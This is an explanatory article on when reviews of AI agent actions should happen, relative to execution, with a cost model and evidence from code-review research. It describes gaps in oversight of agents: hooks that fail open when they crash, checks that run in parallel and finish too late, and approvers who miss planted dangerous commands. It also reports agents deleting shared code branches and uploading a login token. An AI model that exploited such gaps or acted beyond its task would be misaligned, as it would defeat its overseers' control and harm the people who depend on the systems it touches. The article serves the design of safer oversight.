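# Checking Before or After an AI Agent Acts: The Order of Review and Execution in Multi-Agent Pipelines

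## How an agent pipeline proposes, reviews and carries out an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a database connection, and reads the results. Developers use agents to change code, answer customers and maintain databases. Often one component proposes an action, another reviews the proposal and a third carries it out. The amount of harm the review can prevent depends on when it happens and whether the agent can skip it.

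### Agents, scaffolds and roles

A language model alone turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers must add at least tools and a memory that carries information from one model call to the next, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). Software then runs in a loop, sending the model a prompt, executing the action the model picks and returning the result. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what exists before the run, such as the standing instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the software that carries out the run. But the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run, so the distinction rarely holds in practice. Both words can mean the ordinary software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides what runs next.

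The model requests an operation, such as a database query, by producing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The scaffold then carries out the operation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes function calls, shell commands, browser actions and file operations as working this way. Nothing happens until the scaffold acts on the text, so a developer can add a check before it does. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes control mechanisms, such as limits and verification, in its definition of a harness.

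In a multi-agent pipeline, the scaffold passes a task through several agents or programs in a set order. The author proposes an action, the reviewer judges it and the executor carries it out. The reviewer can be a person, a second model or a fixed rule, and the executor is often a plain program that holds the database password.

Developers use role names such as "executor" loosely. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests a planner, an executor and a critic, working in that order on multiple-choice questions. The executor only picks a letter, and the critic can replace it before the pipeline publishes an answer, so the review comes before anything leaves the pipeline. The paper also reports how often a later role repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. As critic, GPT-4o repaired 5.20% and spoiled 0.89%; Claude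 Sonnet 4 repaired 3.04% and spoiled 1.90%. Both models are old now, but a reviewer that can change the work can still damage it.

### One deletion in three orders

Take an invented case. A company sells goods by single order and by subscription, and it asks an agent to remove old rows from its customer table, meaning customers who have ordered nothing since the start of 2019. The author agent writes one database command:

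`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2019-01-01'`

The command matches 41,200 rows, about 3,000 of which belong to subscribers who pay every month. The company keeps subscription payments in a different table, so these people appear to have ordered nothing for years. The command is valid, so the database will run it and raise no error even though the effect is wrong. This is called a silent failure. At midnight a billing program reads the customer table, and anyone missing from it loses their service.

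If the pipeline proposes, reviews and then executes, the reviewer can still prevent all of the damage by refusing the command or sending it back with a condition that spares subscribers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, shows how a scaffold can hold an action for review. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the scaffold records a request for approval instead of executing the call, and it returns a saved state from which the run can resume after a person or a policy decides. The wait can last minutes or days. A long wait is risky because the reviewer approves the text of a command, not its outcome, and a command that was harmless on Friday may match different rows on Monday.

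A reviewer who checks the deletion before it runs can stop it, but won't necessarily know that something is wrong with it. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes a way of grouping an agent's actions into transactions, states formally that every checking mechanism has only a partial view of what the agent has done, and that it cannot reliably tell a harmful history from a harmless one if the two look identical in that view. A reviewer who reads only the deletion command has this problem, because the same command would be correct at a company without subscriptions. Querying the payments table would let the reviewer distinguish the two cases.

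An early check also has to hold the action back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a company attach its own check to run before any tool call, and a refusal blocks the call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that, by default, a check that crashes or times out does not block the call. A mistyped file path to the check can therefore let every call through.

If the last two steps are reversed, the agent proposes an action, the pipeline executes it, and the review comes last. The reviewer may be better informed than before, since it can see how many rows the database deleted, but it is too late to prevent the deletion. Claude Code also allows checks at this stage, and Anthropic lists them as unable to block the call because "the tool already ran". OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a reference page for the same agent software, describes a check that can replace a tool's output with a rejection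 message after the tool has run. This changes what the model reads next but doesn't restore the deleted rows to the customer table.

A reviewer who checks after the agent acts can still prevent further harm. If the company has a backup and the review ends at four in the afternoon, someone can restore the 3,000 subscribers before the billing program runs, but if the review ends the next morning, they have already lost their service. The time between a harmful effect and its discovery and repair is called the exposure time, and it matters when assessing the downsides of a late check. The reviewer can also stop the agent before it applies the same mistaken condition to the next table.

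In the remaining order, the review runs alongside execution. OpenAI's software checks a user's request this way by default. The check and the agent start together, which saves time, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may already have run tools by the time the check fails. The outcome therefore depends on which finishes first. If the check needs five seconds to compare the request with the company's rules on keeping records, and the author needs three to write the command and see it run, the check halts the pipeline two seconds too late. If the author had first spent ten seconds reading the table's documentation, the same check would have halted the pipeline before any rows were deleted. A halt partway through the deletion can still save some rows. If the executor deletes in batches of 1,000 and the halt comes after the twelfth, 29,200 of the matching rows remain.

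Some checks that run in parallel cannot stop an action. Claude Code can run checks in the background, but these cannot block anything, and the model receives their findings on the next turn of the conversation. For the customer table, this amounts to review after execution. OpenAI advises developers to make the agent wait for the check when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and to run the check in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

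### The point of effect

In all three orders, "execute" meant deleting rows from the shared table, but an action can also be executed without changing that table. We can only say whether a review comes before or after an action once we have defined the point of effect, the moment when the action changes something outside the pipeline's private workspace. A pre-action check finishes before that moment, and a post-action check comes after it. *Cordon* sets the boundary in nearly the same place, where a side effect becomes durable or visible to outsiders and can no longer be rolled back automatically. Deleting rows from the shared table takes effect at once even if there is a backup, because the billing program may read the table before anyone restores it.

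A transaction delays the moment when a deletion takes effect. It is a group of database commands that takes effect all together or not at all. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, other users cannot see the changes in an open transaction until it completes. The executor can therefore open a transaction, run the deletion and let the reviewer check which rows are gone from within the same transaction. The reviewer finds the subscribers missing and the executor cancels, so the gap never appears to the billing program. This was a pre-action check because the review came before the deletion took effect, even though the command had already run.

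An open transaction makes other programs wait to change the same rows, so it suits a review that takes seconds. For a longer review, the agent can work on a copy. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a database branch as a named, isolated state that derives from a parent and that users can change independently. With *Git4Data* (2026), a system built on this idea, the agent makes its changes in a branch, a reviewer inspects the differences row by row, and only validated changes go back into the original. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as human users and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

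Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), does something similar for shell commands. It takes a snapshot of the container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) in which the agent works, runs the command there and withholds the output until an approver decides. If the approver accepts the command, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. The approver can therefore judge what the command did, which is much easier than predicting its effects from the text. This works only while the container stays sealed, so Caper blocks outgoing network access, since restoring a snapshot cannot retrieve data that has left.

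Suppose the company's database sends a farewell email whenever a row is deleted from the customer table. If the copy can still reach the mail server, deleting 41,200 rows from it sends 41,200 real emails. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that payments, messages and deleted files often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own the things it has changed. A single task can thus have several points of effect, and some may pass long before the task ends. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) traces many of the errors it studies to effects that are already visible or irreversible while the larger job is still unresolved.

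Software development has its own version of this problem and its own terms for it. Suppose the company wants the clean-up every month and asks the agent for a script instead of a single command. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main one unchanged, and saves its work there as a commit, a recorded change to one or more files. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change on which others can comment. Merging applies the change to the version of the code that everyone shares. Deployment puts that code into service, where it can affect real customers. *About pull requests*, a guide for users of the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a usual sequence in which review comes before the merge.

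Suppose a team merges the script first and reviews it the next day. The review comes too late for colleagues who have already copied the shared code, but it may still protect customers, because the script deletes no rows until it is deployed. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a rule that holds a deployment until a named reviewer approves it, so a check after the merge can still come before the harm. If a merge triggers deployment automatically, almost no time is left for that check. By default, administrators can also skip the check by bypassing GitHub's rule.

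The word "commit" is easy to misread here because it has two meanings. A programmer's commit to a branch affects nobody else until someone merges it, while a database commit completes a transaction and immediately makes its changes, such as deleted rows, visible to everyone.

### Checking the plan, each action or the finished record

Research on agent safety usually groups checks by when they happen during a task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and distinguished checks on the whole plan before any of it runs, on each action as it comes up, and on the complete record once the task is over. For example, the clean-up might have four steps: copy the matching rows to a backup, delete them from the table, email the customers, and delete the backup to save space.

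A reviewer who sees the whole plan can notice that the final step would make any mistake in the second step permanent, and can remove the final step before anything runs. This requires a complete plan, which often does not exist because most agents choose each step after reading the result of the previous one. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if a developer has laid them out in advance.

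Checking each action can handle an agent that decides its steps as it goes, but the check cannot account for steps the agent has not yet generated. When the agent proposes the deletion, the backup still exists and nobody has proposed destroying it, so the check has good reason to approve. When the agent later proposes deleting the backup, a check with a record of the earlier deletion can refuse. A check that judges each command in isolation will probably treat it as routine cleanup.

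Of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues counted 15 of checks on the whole plan, 8 of checks on each action and 6 of checks on the finished record; the other 9 had no defined moment for checking. Seven of the eight systems that check each action can also intervene. These counts are only a rough guide to the field, because when the researchers repeated their search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original studies, along with 11 others that all three screeners would have included.

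A check on the finished record has the most information: the command, the row count, the emails and the missing backup. It is useful for audits and for improving the agent, and it can keep the same script from running next month, but it cannot prevent harm during the task it examines. This limit applies only once the work has taken effect. The survey places Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, among the checks on finished work, but the criticism can still stop anything in a draft that has not left the workspace.

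## What a check costs before an action and after it

The company with the overgrown customer table can check each deletion before or after it happens. Checking beforehand delays every deletion, including the harmless ones, and sometimes blocks a harmless one. Checking afterwards delays nothing but lets some damage happen. Which is better depends on how often the agent is wrong, how bad its mistakes are and how well each check works. The formula below combines these factors and is this reference's own arithmetic, not a published result.

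### The expected cost of each order

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *H* the harm it does if nobody catches it. Without a check, the average harm per action is *pH*. If one deletion in a thousand is harmful and each harmful one costs the company $200,000, the average is $200 per deletion.

Now add a check before the action. Running it costs *c_b*, in model calls or a reviewer's time, and waiting for it costs *w*. It catches a share *d_b* of the harmful actions, so an average harm of *p*(1 − *d_b*)*H* still gets through. It also refuses a share *f* of the harmless actions, and each false refusal loses some value *v*, because the clean-up doesn't happen or somebody spends an hour getting it approved. Harmless actions are 1 − *p* of the total, which gives:

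`cost of checking before = c_b + w + (1 − p)fv + p(1 − d_b)H`

A check after the action costs *c_a* and catches a share *d_a* of the harmful actions. A caught mistake still has two costs, the harm *h* it did before the check caught it, which grows with exposure time, and the cost *u* of undoing it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, and the balance between *h* and *u* differs in two of its entries. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. If a colleague still has a copy, nearly all the cost is *u*. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Cancelling a token is quick, so *u* is small, but *h* depends on who used the token before it was cancelled.

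`cost of checking after = c_a + p[d_a(h + u) + (1 − d_a)H]`

Checking first is cheaper when the "before" cost is below the "after" cost. Rearranging the terms gives:

`(c_b − c_a) + w + (1 − p)fv < p[d_a(h + u) + (d_b − d_a)H]`

The left side is the extra cost of checking first, which the company bears on every action, or nearly every one. The right side is the harm that checking first avoids, which arises only when an action is harmful. If the two checks are equally good at spotting mistakes, *H* drops out, because both let the same share of mistakes through. The right side then includes only the damage and repair from mistakes that the later check would have caught too late.

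Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, reach a similar rule, that a stronger and more costly check is worth using when its extra cost is no more than the expected harm it removes. They tested the rule on simulated pipelines with made-up error rates, so the results support the algebra but provide little evidence about real agents.

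### Three cases

Suppose an agent edits a shared document, and anyone can restore the previous version. If 2% of its edits are harmful, either check catches 80% of those, and a mistake found late costs $50 in confusion and repair, the right side of the inequality is 0.02 × 0.8 × $50, or $0.80. Checking first is worthwhile only if its total extra cost is under 80 cents per edit. An automated check might cost less than that, but two minutes of an engineer's time probably costs more.

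False refusals alone can use up the 80 cents. If the check refuses 5% of harmless edits and each refusal wastes $20 of somebody's time, the refusals cost an average of 98 cents per edit. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking first and accepts some over-refusal because people can recover from it, whereas some harmful actions are permanent. That reasoning is good when the harm would be permanent but weak for edits like these, because there are 49 harmless edits for every harmful one and the small losses add up.

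For deletions from the customer table, suppose only 0.1% are harmful, both checks again catch 80% of those, and a mistake found late costs $100,000, mostly in refunds and lost subscribers. Checking first then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $80 per deletion. That is a hundred times the saving in the editing case, even though harmful mistakes are a twentieth as common.

In both cases the two checks were equally good. Suppose instead that the later check catches 95% of mistakes and the earlier one 80%, because the later reviewer has more information, such as a count of the rows that were deleted. With *p* at 2%, a late catch costing $50 and an uncaught mistake costing $500, the right side is 0.02 × (0.95 × $50 − 0.15 × $500), or −$0.55. Checking first therefore costs an average of 55 cents more per action than checking afterward, even if the check is free and instant. It avoids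 the $50 cost of a late catch, but it misses more mistakes, at $500 each.

The loss arises because the early check replaces the later one. If the company keeps the later check and adds the free early one, its expected harm falls from $1.45 to $0.29 per action, provided the two checks miss mistakes independently. Two checks by the same model would probably miss some of the same mistakes, so the saving would be smaller.

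It isn't obvious whether checking before or after an action catches more errors. *Look Before You Leap* argues that later checks often miss silent failures, because a test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part and a reviewer can overlook a subtly wrong edit. But the early check it proposes establishes only that the pipeline can apply an action unambiguously as written, so the valid command to delete 3,000 paying subscribers would pass.

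The detection rate also depends on who is checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, although the testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was justifying a product change.

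With these rates in the deletion case, where an uncaught mistake costs $200,000 and the later check still catches 80% of mistakes, checking first gains $98 per deletion with the classifier and loses about $53 with the human approvers. Checking first breaks even when the first check catches 40% of mistakes. A company that relies on tired people to approve commands could do better by letting the commands run and checking the results properly, though adding a decent check beforehand would be better still.

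A company can also decline the action, an option the formula lacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent should probably use the address unchecked for routine documents and confirm it before shipping something valuable. If the item is valuable enough and the only available check is unreliable, shipping would be too risky even after the address was confirmed, so the agent should decline without checking. They point out that a check has no value if it cannot change the decision, however much it reduces uncertainty. In the deletion case, a check that catches 80% of mistakes leaves an expected harm of $40 per deletion. If removing the old rows saves the company less than that, it should keep them.

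### Checking every step or only at the end

Most agent tasks involve many actions, so the company must also decide how often to check. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of an error that ruins everything after it. Suppose also that checks are perfect and that nothing takes effect until the whole task passes, so a mistake only means repeating work. Let *c* be the amount of work one check takes, measured in steps.

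Suppose a task has ten steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.95, and a check takes *c* times as much work as a step. If the pipeline checks every step, the agent repeats only the step that failed. Each step takes 1/0.95 attempts on average, so the task takes as much work as 10(1 + *c*)/0.95 steps, or about 10.5 + 10.5*c*. If the pipeline checks once at the end, any error sends the agent back to the beginning. All ten steps succeed with probability 0.95^10, about 0.60, so the task takes as much work as (10 + *c*)/0.60 steps, or about 16.7 + 1.67*c*. Checking every step takes less work if *c* is less than about 0.7.

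That threshold falls to about 0.11 if the agent errs on 1% of steps instead of 5%, because ten steps in a row then succeed 90% of the time. When an agent is more reliable, each check must use far fewer resources to justify checking every step.

On longer tasks, though, checking every step takes less work. At 5% error and a hundred steps, the agent would need about 169 full runs before one passed a final check. Checking every step would take about 105 checks, fewer than the 169 final checks, so it is better however much work each check takes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which needs just over a million moves. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was several votes ahead, and it finished without a mistake. Restarting from the beginning after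 each error would have been hopeless. The puzzle suits this method unusually well, though, because it divides into tiny steps with one right answer each.

There is no need to choose between the extremes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the cost of checking every *k* steps and returning to the last approved state after a failure. For *n* steps with error rate ε, it is:

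`cost = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)`

Setting *k* to 1 or to *n* gives the two cases above. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the interval that minimizes total work is roughly the square root of *c*/ε. Zhao and colleagues tested this on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with GPT-6 Astra. The model erred on 4.9% of steps, and each check took 0.874 times as much work as a step. Checking every four steps took the least work, measured as the equivalent of 25.2 steps, with one failure in 100 chains. With those figures, the formula gives about 32 steps for checking every step and 38 for a single final check. Ordinary software did part of the checking, and that work was not counted, so the result looks slightly better than it should.

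Checks vary widely in the cost and time they add. *Sherlock* (2025) measured single verifiers that multiplied the cost of producing an output by as much as 53.2 and the time by as much as 28.9. *VReAct* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which fixed rules in ordinary code made eight of the nine corrections without any model calls. Rules like these can run at every step, while a verifier at the upper end of *Sherlock*'s range would make sense only for a very long or very dangerous task.

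On coding tasks, checking every step has helped little. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested an agent that generated three possible actions at each step and let a verifier choose. The agent solved 76.2% of tasks, against 75.5% without the verifier, and needed 38.2 steps instead of 46.4, but the total cost was 2.16 times as high. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared checking every five steps with checking only when the agent declared itself finished. With the paper's improved verifier, success rose from 24.9% to 26.5% on a computer-use test and from 54.0% to 54.9% on a web-browsing test.

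One reason for the small gains may be that agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies this self-recovery and describes a tradeoff in which waiting gives the agent a chance to recover but wastes further work if it doesn't. In the ten-step calculation, every error lasts until a check finds it, so the calculation overstates the value of checking early for an agent that often recovers.

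The assumption of perfect checks matters too. If a check catches 80% of errors and never refuses correct work, about 10% of ten-step tasks still end up wrong with a check at every step, compared with 12% with a single final check. The main benefit of checking every step is then saved work, provided the final check is equally good at finding errors, which isn't true in some pipelines. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures at the first stage of a pipeline in which four agents wrote a financial report. GPT-4o, an older model, detected 72.0% of them straight away but only 50.9% in the finished report, because later agents had turned the figures into calculations and then into prose.

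Singh and Pawar also report that checks at every handoff left 16.2% of the false figures in the final report, against 58.4% with the same check only at the end. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because no agent ran after the final check to correct any errors it flagged. Checking at every handoff also lowered quality scores from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, largely because later agents often left out a rejected figure without putting the right one in its place.

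Checking late can do more than waste work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that restarting a task doesn't reverse its effects on outside services. If step three of the ten sends an email to every customer, the company should check before that step, even if it saves every other check for the end.

### Whether late repair costs more

The formula includes the cost of undoing a mistake only when the check comes after the action. Software engineers have long believed that this cost grows steeply with delay, a claim made famous by Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The first item in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) is that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design. Boehm and Basili added "often" to an earlier version of the claim because the ratio was closer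 to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a range of 50 to 200 times for mistakes in requirements. The reasoning is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with wrong tests and manuals.

These numbers have little evidence behind them. One popular chart credits them to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but according to the newsletter Computer Things, no such study exists. In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Berry could trace the figures only to a textbook that cites course notes from 1981.

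Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the effect in 47,376 defects logged in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers recorded when each defect entered the project, when they removed it and how long the work took. Menzies and colleagues grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose, then tested whether those that survived into later phases took longer to fix.

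Most comparisons showed no statistically clear increase in the time needed to fix mistakes found later. The median coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing. Mistakes in requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system testing, but the times varied so much that the difference could be chance. The one exception was planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, times rose no more than about threefold.

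Other data show a moderate rise. Jones's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* plots about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Fixing time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases a mistake had survived, so a mistake that lasted four phases took about twice as long to fix as one that lasted one phase. Berry's table of published estimates includes a 2016 study in which a requirements mistake cost 6.7 times as much to fix in testing as at the start. For repairs before delivery, then, the increase could plausibly be anywhere from zero to severalfold, and a hundredfold increase looks like an exception.

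The study by Menzies and colleagues covered only projects that followed the same development method, with careful reviews at every phase, and it ignored how serious each defect was. Above all, the data stop before delivery, when no customer had yet used the software, so the study measured something close to *u* with *h* at zero. The results suggest that a late check inside the workspace often adds little work, but they don't show what happens once an agent has deleted live customer records, where most of the loss is the harm done before anyone notices.

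It also predates AI-written code. Berry hypothesizes that people will need much longer to correct model-written code because nobody on the team knows how it works, but this still needs testing. If he is right, *u* is larger for agents than these studies imply, at least where people make the repairs.

### What the formula leaves out

The company rarely knows *p*. Suppose its agent has made 1,000 deletions and nobody has found a harmful one. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, checking first would gain $240 per deletion in the example above, but at one in 100,000 it would gain 80 cents. Silent failures make the problem worse, because an unnoticed harmful deletion looks like a harmless one in the record.

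An average also hides rare, very large harms. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. A company that runs one unchecked deletion a month, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200,000 each time, has an expected loss of $2,400 a year. It will lose nothing in almost every year and $200,000 in a bad one, so the average is a poor guide if a loss that size would put it out of business. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second condition to their rule, so that the agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit.

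Finally, whoever does the calculation tends to count only their own losses. The $100,000 in the deletion case covers the company's refunds and lost business. If each of the 3,000 subscribers also loses $100 when their service stops, a late catch costs $400,000 in total, and checking first is worth $320 per deletion instead of $80. Unless a law or contract makes the company pay for its subscribers' losses, it has little financial reason to spend more than $80 per deletion on checking first.

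## Code review before or after merging

Software teams have reviewed code both before and after merging for decades, and many have left public records of who reviewed which change, how soon and with what comments. These records give rough values for two quantities in the cost formula: the wait that an early check imposes and the exposure time that a late check allows.

Programmers call the two orders review-then-commit and commit-then-review. Under review-then-commit, someone other than the author must review a change before it enters the shared code. Under commit-then-review, trusted developers may add a change at once, and others review it afterwards. In the older projects that used these rules, a commit changed the shared code directly, as a merge does now.

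### Apache's two rules

Apache, for years the most widely used web server, used both rules at the same time, reviewing some changes before merging and others after. *Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) compared the two using the project's archived email and code changes. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) repeated the work on Apache and five other projects: Subversion, FreeBSD, Linux, KDE and Gnome. The 2014 figures are better to use because that study searched for any email containing a code change, not just those with "[PATCH]" in the subject line, and found 1,236 more Apache contributions.

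The project let trusted developers commit changes before review. A newcomer had to email a proposed change to the project's mailing list, where developers discussed and revised it until someone with commit rights was willing to add it. After a commit, the version control system automatically emailed the change to a second list, and the project expected its core developers to read everything sent there. Any core developer could veto a change, and the project would then remove it from the shared code.

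Apache also had an intermediate rule, under which a core developer could post a change, ask for comments by a certain date and treat silence as approval. This resembles the automated check that lets a tool call through when the check times out. An objection still stops the change, but it can go ahead if a reviewer is away.

Rigby and colleagues looked at the written policies of 25 open-source projects. At least nine allowed commit-then-review, but all nine also used review-then-commit and exempted only some people or some changes from it. Mozilla and MySQL exempted nobody, and even core developers needed two reviewers before committing.

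Between 1996 and 2005, Apache's developers made about 32,000 commits, and about 2,600 (8%) drew a reply. People also emailed about 4,600 changes for review before committing them, and 74% drew a reply. By custom, developers replied only when they had something to add, so Rigby and colleagues treated a reply to a commit as a sign of a possible problem. Somebody may have checked the other 92% of commits and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have looked. Either way, a commit that gets no reply stays in the shared code, whereas a change emailed for review normally stays out if nobody responds.

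### Review times, participation and issues

Review before merging took a median of 23 to 46 hours, depending on the project, from the author's email to the last comment. In review after merging, the median time to the first comment was 1.9 to 4.0 hours, and the whole discussion took 5.6 to 19.4 hours. A quarter of the first comments took longer than about 9 to 13 hours, and only 2% to 3% of the issues surfaced after more than a week.

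Reviewing a hundred commits before merging, at about a day each, adds roughly 2,400 hours of waiting. Reviewing them after merging, at Apache's rate of replies, leaves eight questionable changes in the shared code for about three hours each, or 24 hours in all. On these figures, reviewing first is worthwhile only if an hour with a questionable change in the shared code does a hundred times as much harm as an hour of waiting. That is possible, since a broken build can stop a whole team while an author who is waiting can usually work on something else. But a hundredfold difference is large, which helps to explain why experienced volunteers liked the rule.

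The calculation makes late review look better than it is, though. Medians don't show the slow cases, and a problem still has to be fixed after the first comment. The figures also leave out mistakes that drew no comment, which remained exposed until a user ran into them.

Fewer people took part in reviews after merging. The median was one reviewer, compared with two in nearly all the projects when review came before merging. At Apache, a small group of regulars took part in 72% of the reviews after merging.

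Comparing raw medians is risky because the two rules covered different people and probably different changes. Rigby and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models that adjust for the author's and reviewers' experience, the author's recent activity, the size of the change and the number of reviewers. They state the results relative to Apache's review-then-commit. Converted into comparisons within each project, commit-then-review looks like this:

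| Project | Length of review | Issues raised per review |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 37% shorter | 26% fewer |
| Subversion | 49% shorter | 35% fewer |
| FreeBSD | 53% shorter | 37% fewer |
| KDE | 78% shorter | 23% fewer |

In all four projects, late reviews were faster and raised fewer issues. Late reviewers may be less careful, but the issue counts alone don't show this, because they include every place where a reviewer broke into the quoted code to comment, even with a question or a misunderstanding. Reviewers may raise small points about proposed code that they would let go once it was merged. Trusted developers may also write code with less to criticise, in ways that years of experience don't reflect. The models account for 29% of the variation in review time and about half of the variation in issues, so such explanations remain plausible.

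The value of checking first depends on which explanation is right. In the earlier example of an agent editing a shared document, both checks caught 80% of the mistakes, and checking first was worth 80 cents per edit. Suppose the late check catches a quarter fewer mistakes, or 60%, and an uncaught mistake costs $500. Checking first is then worth 0.02 × (0.6 × $50 + 0.2 × $500), or $2.60 per edit. If the missing quarter consists of remarks about spacing instead, checking first is still worth 80 cents.

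One Apache developer worried that commit-then-review would turn into "commit-then-whatever" as the project got busier. But in the archives of Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD, the number of late reviews per month rose and fell with the number of commits, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. In KDE the correlation was only 0.16, but KDE is a family of projects with their own rules, and some of them may not have used late review at all. A high correlation means that reviewers' comments kept pace with the work, but it doesn't measure what share of the bad commits they caught.

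### A simulation of the two orders

Ideally, someone would assign otherwise identical teams to the two rules and follow them for years. *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation* (Baum, Kortum and colleagues, 2017) simulates this experiment. Its model, first published in 2016, is a discrete event simulation, a program that jumps from one event to the next, such as a developer finishing a task or a reviewer finding a bug, and tracks who is free to do what. The simulated teams took tasks from a shared queue. Baum and colleagues varied team size, developer skill and other conditions, and simulated three years of each team's work under each rule.

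They compared three outcomes. Efficiency was the amount of work finished, measured in the points teams use to estimate task size. Quality was the number of bugs that reached customers. Cycle time was how long a feature took from the start of work to delivery.

In many of the simulated settings, the order made no practical difference to efficiency or quality. Where quality did differ, it tended to be higher with review after merging, because colleagues start using a change as soon as it is in the shared code and find some of its bugs before customers do. Review after merging tended to be more efficient in small teams, and review before merging in large or unskilled ones. A bug in the shared code interrupts everyone who runs into it, so bugs disrupt more people in a large team.

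Reviewing before merging lengthened cycle time when one task depended on another. Suppose three tasks take a day each to write, each task builds on the one before it, and each review takes a day and finds nothing. With review before merging, the developers write on days one, three and five, and the last review ends on day six. With review after merging, they write on days one, two and three, and the last review ends on day four. If the tasks are independent, the gap disappears, because the author can start the next task while a colleague reviews the previous one. When tasks do depend on each other, the risk of reviewing after merging is that if the first task's review finds a serious flaw on day two, a developer has already spent that day building on it.

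Baum and colleagues turned the results into rules of thumb. A team with a working review process should usually keep its current order, because the gain is unlikely to justify the effort of changing it. It should switch to committing first if features take too long to deliver, and to reviewing first if bugs in the shared code keep disrupting developers. A team starting from nothing should review first if outsiders contribute code, if its members tend to skip reviews, or if it delivers changes to customers continuously or at very short intervals. Large teams should also review first if they can accept longer cycle times. A small, skilled team in a company should commit first.

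The simulation's weak point is its inputs. In *Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, a forum discussion, Tobias B. (2016) describes building the model with colleagues and says that nobody had measured values from a real project for a large share of the inputs. The team validated the model mainly by showing it to practitioners, two of whom went through it in detail. He adds that with better data they would probably have analysed that data instead of building a model. The simulation is good at exposing mechanisms that a simple cost formula misses, such as the accidental testing, but its finding of "no practical difference" is only as reliable as its guesses about how often people make mistakes and how often reviewers spot them.

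### Large companies review first

The large companies that researchers have studied review code before merging it. *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) examined Microsoft's Bing, Office and SQL Server, the Google-led projects Android and Chromium OS, and the chip maker AMD. Their products and release schedules were very different. Bing's developers released changes continuously, for example, while Office shipped as a boxed product. Yet all of these groups had settled on small changes, about two active reviewers, and a review before the code entered the shared version.

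Rigby and Bird argue that when unrelated organisations develop the same habits, those habits probably work. This is reasonable evidence that early review is practical at scale, but weaker evidence that it beats late review, because none of the companies ran both orders side by side. Companies also copy each other, hire each other's engineers and use similar tools, which could also explain the shared habits. For instance, Google's engineers wrote the review tool for Android because they wanted to keep working the way they did inside the company.

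Review times may explain more about when teams review code than the convergence does. The median review took 14.7 hours at Bing, 17.5 at AMD and 20.8 on Android, the slowest of the six. At the telecoms company Lucent in the 1990s, where reviewers inspected large pieces of finished work in formal meetings, the median was 10 days. Much of the difference came from making changes smaller, with a median of 44 lines on Android and at AMD compared with 263 at Lucent. Waiting ten days for a review gives developers a strong reason to commit first, and that reason is much weaker when the review takes less than a day.

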